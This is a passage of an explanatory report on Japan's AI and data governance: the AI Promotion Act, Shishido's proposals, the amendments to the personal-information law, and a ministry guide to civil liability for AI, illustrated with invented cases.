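The study group heard from companies at its next meeting, on 10 September. Naohiro Furukawa, a lawyer at the AI company ABEJA, agreed with Shishido that nobody can judge an AI system's risk without considering how it is used. But he concluded that existing laws, rules for particular fields and soft law were enough, and opposed rules for general-purpose models. He thought most compulsory disclosure was pointless. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, had no common method or test data, so companies' results could not be compared.

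Shuhei Fujimura of Preferred Networks, another Japanese AI company, put more trust in the market. He argued that bad AI tends to disappear by itself, because developers fear for their reputations and business customers avoid unethical products. He wanted legislation only where this fails. He also argued that start-ups could not handle heavy reporting duties, and that a country that regulated strictly at first and relaxed later would never catch up.

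The market argument is weak in a case like Ms Mori's, because Minato's customer is the bank, not her. If the chatbot wrongly turns away a few good borrowers, the bank loses a little interest income and may never find out, but she loses her shop. Reputation protects her only if someone discovers the error and publishes it.

Furukawa's point about testing is harder to answer, because an audit needs a standard and Shishido does not propose one. Japan has since filled part of this gap. One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a law-firm newsletter, reports that Japan adopted ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, as a national standard in August 2025 and had its first accredited certification body by January 2026. But this certification covers how a company manages AI, not whether a particular chatbot treats loan applicants fairly.

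The members only partly agreed with the companies. According to the Cabinet Office minutes, several found a mix of field-specific laws and soft law convincing, while others asked whether existing laws could cover things their drafters never imagined, such as driverless cars. One suggested requiring developers to supply information so that users could judge the risk, much as Shishido had proposed.

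### What the AI Promotion Act adopted

By February 2025 the plan to regulate powerful models had been dropped. The study group's interim report instead proposed relying on existing laws and voluntary efforts, coordinated by a central body. Habuka attributes this to the difficulty of assessing advanced models, the retreat from regulation in the United States, worries about overregulation in Europe, and the October 2024 election, which left the Diet without a clear majority.

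The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September. Most of its 28 articles are addressed to the state, and it has no penalties. The government issued a guideline on appropriate AI development and use in December 2025. The more practical AI guidelines for business, which the communications and economy ministries first published in April 2024, reached version 1.2 in March 2026. The table compares the opinion with these rules as they stood in August 2026.

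| Shishido's opinion, August 2024 | The Act and the rules around it, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Combine hard and soft law | An act without penalties, non-binding guidelines and existing laws |
| Put AI rules into the law of each field, with further rules for risks common to many fields | Existing laws continue to apply; the Act sets no binding requirements for foundation models |
| Divide duties among developers, providers and users | The Act puts all three under one heading; the guidelines for business distinguish them |
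| Developers disclose what others need to know | The December guideline asks companies to explain data sources, limits and prohibited uses |
| Regulate general-purpose systems, for example through audits | No duty to undergo an audit |
| Create a central coordinating body | An AI Strategy Headquarters under the prime minister, with every minister as a member |
| Review the rules continually | A basic plan that the government intends to revise every year, and a promise to keep reviewing the Act |
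| Commit openly to the G7's democratic values | The Act requires guidelines in line with international norms |

The headquarters is the closest match to Shishido's proposals. Hirano expects it to act as a command centre and to support ministries when AI use may break the laws they oversee. But other people also wanted such a body, and the study group heard many witnesses, so the resemblance does not show that the drafters followed Shishido.

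The largest difference concerns duties. Article 7, the only provision that really addresses companies, covers their duties to try to actively use AI and to cooperate with government policy. It applies to Kaede, Minato and the bank, but does not say what they owe each other or Ms Mori. It is also unclear how binding the duty to cooperate is. One Asia Lawyers note that the Act says companies "must" cooperate, which is stronger than its wording on using AI, but Hirano recalls the government telling the Diet that companies need only make their best efforts.

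Article 16 of the Act requires the state to study cases in which improper AI use has violated people's rights, and then to take measures such as guidance or advice. Press reports suggest that the state may also name the companies concerned, which a bank, for example, would take seriously. Still, this is far from the combination Shishido described, because the new hard law mostly organises the government and leaves companies' conduct to guidelines and older statutes.

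### The case for a binding law

Before the Act, some lawyers had urged Japan to follow other democracies. 三部 (2023), in *EU・米国・中国におけるAI規制の動きとIT企業に求められる対応*, pointed out that the EU, the United States and Canada all had similar AI bills, and asked whether Japan really meant to take a different approach.

That argument has since weakened. In January 2025, Canada's bill lapsed and the United States withdrew its main executive order on AI. Before its law on high-risk AI took effect, Colorado replaced it with a narrower one about disclosure. The EU passed its AI Act, which counts assessing a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, but in July 2026 it postponed the duties for such systems to December 2027. All this supports Shishido's warning that early general laws tend to fail to achieve their aims. It does not show that Japan needs no binding rules, and the EU's duties to tell people when they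 are dealing with a chatbot or AI-generated content took effect on time in August 2026.

Binding rules might not meet much resistance in Japan. Ryo Ogawa interviewed companies and surveyed citizens for a working paper that the University of Tokyo published in November 2024. Both groups widely accepted that rules should be stricter where the risk is greater. During the debate on the AI bill, critics in the Diet also argued that requiring best efforts and cooperation was not enough. Committees in both houses then passed resolutions asking the government to consider regulation in proportion to risk if existing laws cannot deal with new dangers.

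Hirano defends the order of events, arguing that legislators need facts to justify a penalty and that many of the risks have not yet materialised. If the authorities first enforce existing laws, he argues, the real gaps will become visible and the Diet can fill them. He compares the Act to Japan's equal employment law, which began without strict rules and acquired them later. Shishido objected to a general statute in 2024 for a similar reason, which was that so little was yet known.

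People may not realise that AI has wronged them. Hirano became interested in the subject when students in his seminar told him that they had failed job interviews conducted by AI. When he asked why they thought they had been rejected, they said they did not know and could do nothing about it. Students like these will not bring the government a case to study under Article 16, and neither will Ms Mori if the bank never mentions the chatbot. The government therefore has to look for gaps itself rather than wait for them to become visible, for instance by requiring the audits that Shishido proposed for general-purpose systems.

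## Data, AI in public administration and liability for harm

Shishido sits on the Council for Digital Administrative and Fiscal Reform, a Cabinet body under the prime minister that looks for ways to keep public services running with fewer people. Members submit short written opinions under their own names. In 2024 Shishido asked the government to plan its AI and data policies together. By 2026 he was proposing at which stages of an AI system's life the rules should apply.

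### One policy for data and AI

In his opinion of 12 November 2024, *第 8 回デジタル行財政改革会議における意見* (宍戸, 2024), Shishido argued that the problems of data and AI were merging and that the government should not handle them separately. For example, officials who decide which hospitals may share records also decide what data a medical AI can be trained on.

He also said Japan urgently needed a policy on how national and local government use AI, partly so that it could join the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI. This treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe may join. It applies directly to public authorities but gives each country more choice about how to deal with private companies. Among other things, it requires that people can get enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or substantially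 influenced, which a government would struggle to guarantee without a policy for its own offices.

Japan signed the convention on 11 February 2025, but it becomes a party only when it ratifies, which requires the Diet's approval. In May 2025 the Digital Agency issued a guideline on how ministries should buy and use generative AI, under which each ministry appoints a chief AI officer. The guideline does not bind cities and prefectures, which make many of the welfare and health decisions that affect people most.

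From 2022 to 2026, Shishido also led a research project on law and politics in the digital era, described in KAKEN's *Research on Transaction between Law and Politics over "Public" in the Digital Era*. Its subjects include automated decisions in administration and the more basic question of whether law and politics must remain human activities. Four of its members, led by Naomi Aoki, examined whether the type of explanation affects how accurate, fair and trustworthy an algorithmic decision seems to the people it concerns. This is relevant to the convention because an explanation can satisfy people without helping them find a mistake.

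The rest of the 2024 opinion is about data. That April, Shishido had asked for a forum to examine rights over data of all kinds, including who should benefit from data that identifies nobody. In the opinion, he welcomed the council's decision to draw up a basic policy. He wanted the council to find out why organisations shared so little data even where no law stopped them, and he thought the government should, if necessary, make rules that actively promote sharing. The council adopted the policy on 13 June 2025, according to *IT-Report 2025 Winter* (2025), a magazine from the Japanese digital policy institute JIPDEC.

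Shishido wrote that the use of data should serve "freedom through data". He does not define the phrase, but it seems to mean that data should widen what people can do, whereas privacy law usually protects them from what others do with data. For example, a patient whose hospitals share records could change doctors without repeating every test. He set the condition that the organisations using data, and society as a whole, must build the governance needed to keep finding and reducing the risks.

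### The dispute over personal data

In April 2026 the Cabinet sent the Diet a bill to amend the Act on the Protection of Personal Information. Most of the argument was about an exception for compiling statistics and similar work, which can include developing AI. The exception lets organisations obtain and share personal data for such work without the person's consent, as the lawyer Masayuki Watanabe explains in *個人情報保護法ニュースNo19* (2026), a law-firm newsletter. The data can include medical histories with names and addresses.

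The privacy objection is that patients lose control over some of the most sensitive facts about them. They gave those facts to a doctor to get treatment, and a company they have never heard of may now hold that information. Removing names does not fully solve the problem. Data that identifies nobody when it leaves one organisation may identify someone once the recipient matches it with other data, as the introduction to a 2021 issue of NII Today, the magazine of the National Institute of Informatics, pointed out.

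In an interview in NII Today's *From Personal Information to Privacy* (2021), Shishido described how privacy had grown from the protection of private life to include limits on combining data and using it out of context. He had served on the panel behind a 2020 government guidebook on privacy governance, which asks companies to manage privacy risks even where the data-protection law does not apply. In *ビジネス変革とプライバシー保護の両立* (JIPDEC, 2020), a conversation about the guidebook, he observed that data a company collects incidentally can acquire unexpected value. This makes consent a weak safeguard, because people cannot meaningfully agree to a use nobody has thought of yet. He also wrote about personal-data law and data governance in a 2022 article for the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence.

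Consent has practical limits too. Masahiro Kurita, a law professor at Nagoya University, writes in *AI・機械学習と個人の権利* (2025) that a developer who gathers text from the internet would have to find the passages that contain sensitive information, identify the people concerned and ask each of them for consent, at a cost that could stop the work. He also reports the worry that people who face constant, detailed requests will agree without reading them.

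Shishido answered the bill's critics on 7 July 2026 in *第 14 回デジタル行財政改革会議における意見* (宍戸, 2026). He observed that much of the criticism concerned what happens after the data changes hands, when a company trains an AI system and somebody uses it. He therefore proposed looking at the whole cycle of data acquisition, training, the system's judgments or output, and retraining. He said the government should identify the risks in this cycle and impose effective rules at suitable "control points".

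### An invented example: a city's health records

Suppose a city holds the annual check-up results of 40,000 residents and wants to prevent kidney failure. It asks a company to build a model that predicts who is at risk. A rule could apply at five points.

At collection, the city could have to tell residents about possible later uses and record only what the check-up needs.

When the city passes the records to the company, the law could require the city to replace names with codes, publish the arrangement and forbid other uses by contract. A separate chapter of the act covers public bodies and already lets them disclose personal information if the sole purpose is statistics or academic research, unless this would unjustly harm someone's interests.

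The company might have to train the model in a secure system, test whether anyone can extract a resident's record from the finished model, and then delete the data.

Next, the model ranks the residents, and the city's nurses visit those at the top of the list. The company used many people's data to find a pattern, but the city now applies that pattern to individual residents. A rule for this stage could leave the decision to a nurse, let residents refuse a visit, and forbid the city to give the scores to employers or insurers.

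Retraining can also bias the model, because nurses find illness mainly in the districts they visit. The new data makes those districts look less healthy than the rest, and the updated model sends still more nurses there. Asking for consent at the original check-up would not have prevented this. The city could offer tests to some residents with low scores and compare the model's errors by district before each update.

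The example supports Shishido's view that a rule about sharing is not enough by itself. But his proposal does not fully answer the privacy objection, because some harm comes from the transfer itself. If the company leaks the names and diagnoses, rules about the model's output will not help. The proposal also does nothing for a resident who does not want a company to have the records.

His approach also depends on someone creating the later controls. The AI Promotion Act contains no binding requirements for training or output, so Japan has relaxed the rules at one point before strengthening them at the others. The EU dealt with several points in a single law, its 2025 regulation on health data. Researchers and companies must apply for a permit and work in a secure environment, patients can opt out, and nobody may use the data to set insurance premiums or make other decisions that harm the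 people concerned. Shishido had cited this scheme in 2024 as consistent with strong data protection. Japan began discussing a counterpart around September 2025, according to a lecture by a data protection lawyer, *個人情報保護法第二次3年ごと見直しとデータ利活用関係法制の現状* (板倉, 2026).

The Diet passed the personal-information bill without waiting for that counterpart. An upper-house committee approved it the day after Shishido submitted his opinion, and the full house passed it on 10 July, according to 三宅法律事務所's *個人情報保護法ニュースNo21 令和8年改正法成立 衆参附帯決議* (2026). Committees in both houses attached resolutions of 14 points each, which the law firm expects to guide the detailed rules. The government promulgated the act on 17 July, and some provisions, including some on penalties, take effect on 17 January 2027. In *個人情報保護法ニュースNo22 令和8年改正個人情報保護法の公布* (渡邉, 2026), Watanabe writes that the act changes duties, enforcement and sanctions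 together, so it is neither simple deregulation nor simple tightening. On 26 August the privacy commission considered an outline of the orders and rules it still had to write, listed in e-Gov Data Portal's *資料1 個人情報の保護に関する法律等の一部を改正する法律 政令・規則等で定める事項の全体像(案)について* (2026). How strong the safeguards are in practice will depend partly on those rules.

### Learning from accidents

In the July opinion Shishido also asked the government to take agile governance more seriously. The government had adopted the principle in 2021, but he thought ministries and companies still needed to put it into practice more fully. As an example, he cited a plan for the Japan Transport Safety Board, which investigates aircraft, rail and shipping accidents, to quickly and effectively find the causes of accidents involving self-driving vehicles. He wanted to apply the lessons in other fields and to reform regulation, sanctions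 and liability together.

It makes sense to reform these together because each affects what investigators can learn. If a self-driving bus hits a cyclist, investigators need the vehicle's data and frank accounts from its engineers. Engineers who fear prosecution have good reason to say little, and a company that expects to pay heavy damages may resist disclosing a fault. The government could reduce penalties for companies that cooperate and ensure the cyclist is compensated without having to prove who was at fault. Regulators could then use the findings to change the safety rules for every bus. Victims may see leniency as letting the company off, so the reform also needs firm penalties for anyone who hides evidence. Shishido's one-page opinion does not settle how to balance leniency and punishment.

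He also wanted the Digital Agency to help train people in AI governance, including by retraining, and to pool what they learn. He praised a draft of the second AI Basic Plan for naming such specialists among the people Japan needs. The Cabinet adopted the plan a week later, on 14 July, according to One Asia Lawyers.

### Who pays when AI causes harm

The economy ministry had already begun work on liability. In August 2025 it convened a ten-member study group under Tadashi Otsuka, a professor at Waseda University, to examine how existing civil liability law applies when an AI system contributes to an accident. Shishido was an ordinary member. There was little case law, and the ministry believed that uncertainty about who would pay was discouraging companies from using AI.

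The group met four times, and the ministry published the resulting guide in April 2026 as *AI利活用における民事責任の解釈適用に関する手引き* (経済産業省, 2026). It creates no new rules, and courts may disagree with it. The published minutes do not attribute remarks to individual members, so the guide's conclusions can be attributed only to the group.

Under Japan's civil code, people are negligent if they could have foreseen a harm and failed in a duty to prevent it. This is hard to apply when no human made the decision, so the group divided AI into two types. "Assisting" AI supports a person who still makes the final decision and owes the same care as they would without it. "Replacing" AI takes over the decision. A system counts as replacing AI only if it achieves something that would be impractical if a human checked every decision, and if it is roughly as accurate and safe as an ordinary person doing the same work.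 Its user has a duty to design and run the whole process properly, but not to check every output.

The group took this idea from Supreme Court decisions about cash machines. No clerk examines each withdrawal, so in 2003 the court asked whether the bank had taken care over the system as a whole to prevent unauthorized withdrawals.

The group applied the distinction to seven invented cases, which the ministry set out in a summary of the guide.

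| Case | Type of AI | The group's view |
|---|---|---|
| A delivery driver follows an AI route onto a bad road and damages a parcel | Assisting | The driver is usually negligent, and the haulage firm is liable too |
| A lawyer loses a case after relying on precedents the AI invented | Assisting | The lawyer should have checked them |
| A clothing firm advertises with a generated image that closely resembles a celebrity | Assisting | The firm is probably liable even if it did not notice; the developer may be liable if it markets the tool for making such images |
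| A tenant-screening tool disadvantages women or residents of one area | Assisting | Developer and user must look for bias in the system as a whole |
| An inspection service misses a blade in a handbag, which injures a customer | Replacing | One miss does not make the service negligent if it designed and ran the process well |
| A warehouse robot hits a worker | Replacing | The maker is probably liable if a bug disabled the safety stop; the warehouse may be liable if it neglected maintenance |
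| A customer-service agent wrongly tells a buyer that a course qualifies for a public subsidy | Either | It is too early to fix each party's duties in detail |

Members disagreed about how much to expect of human checkers. At the second meeting, recorded in 経済産業省's *第 2 回 AI 利活用における民事責任の在り方に関する研究会 議事要旨* (2025), one speaker cited evidence that people pay less attention when they work with a very accurate AI. The speaker also mentioned a lawsuit abroad in which a doctor had rejected an AI's correct diagnosis and the patient was treated too late. On this view, the law should not automatically blame someone who misses an AI's error. The guide lists a similar point for further study, but keeps the ordinary standard of care for the lawyer.

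The tenant-screening case is the closest to the florist's loan. A letting agent usually cannot tell from one refusal that the tool disadvantages women. According to the ministry's slides for the fourth meeting, members thought that discrimination by AI appears as a statistical tendency, so checking for it after launch matters more than a duty to detect it in each decision. They also rejected the excuse that the AI was a black box. The florist's bank would therefore have to examine the chatbot's recommendations as a group, much as Shishido's scheme would require.

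She would still have to prove her case, and the Japanese group did much less to help with that than to clarify what a company should do. The bank and the developer hold the evidence, and they may refuse to hand over documents that contain trade secrets. A court can weigh their secrecy against her need, but the group thought that judges should presume negligence only in exceptional cases. Product liability does not require negligence, but it would not help her, because in Japan it covers physical goods and not software on its own. The EU has extended its product liability rules to software and gave member states until December 2026 to adopt the change.

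The guide also gives soft law some legal weight. A company can use its compliance with the government's AI guidelines for business as evidence that it took reasonable care, although neither following nor ignoring them decides the case. This is one way to connect regulation with liability, as Shishido recommends. The guide is less useful to the city in the health example because it deals with businesses. A resident whom the nurses overlooked would probably have to sue under the separate law on compensation by public bodies.

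### Rules fitted to the individual

According to NII, Shishido began a four-year research project in 2026 on how law should respond to digital technology, starting from the idea of "personalized law". The American and Israeli law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat developed this idea in a 2021 book. They proposed using data to fit legal rules to each person. A careful driver with quick reactions might have a higher speed limit than a driver with a record of accidents, and a shop might have to give an inexperienced customer longer to cancel a purchase.

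Article 14 of Japan's constitution guarantees equality under the law, and the courts read it as allowing distinctions that have a reasonable basis. Supporters of personalized law can argue that a uniform rule is unfair because it treats people with different risks and needs alike. Japanese law already sets different rules by age or income, and more data would make these categories more precise.

The opposing argument is that the law should not treat a prediction about people as something they have done. If drivers from one district have more accidents, a computer may give a careful driver from that district a lower limit because of the neighbours' accidents. Drivers could also find it hard to know or challenge the law that applies to them if the limit depended on hundreds of facts and changed with every update. Tembot Misostishkhov's *Personalized Law and Fundamental Rights* (2020) also connects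 personalized law with discrimination and fully automated decisions.

The study group's tenant-screening case raises a similar problem. In one version, the tool learns by itself to treat living in a certain area as a risk, and the companies respond by having a person review those applications. If a landlord needs a good reason for such a distinction, a legislature that wrote it into law would need at least as good a reason, because people cannot avoid a law the way tenants can look for another landlord.
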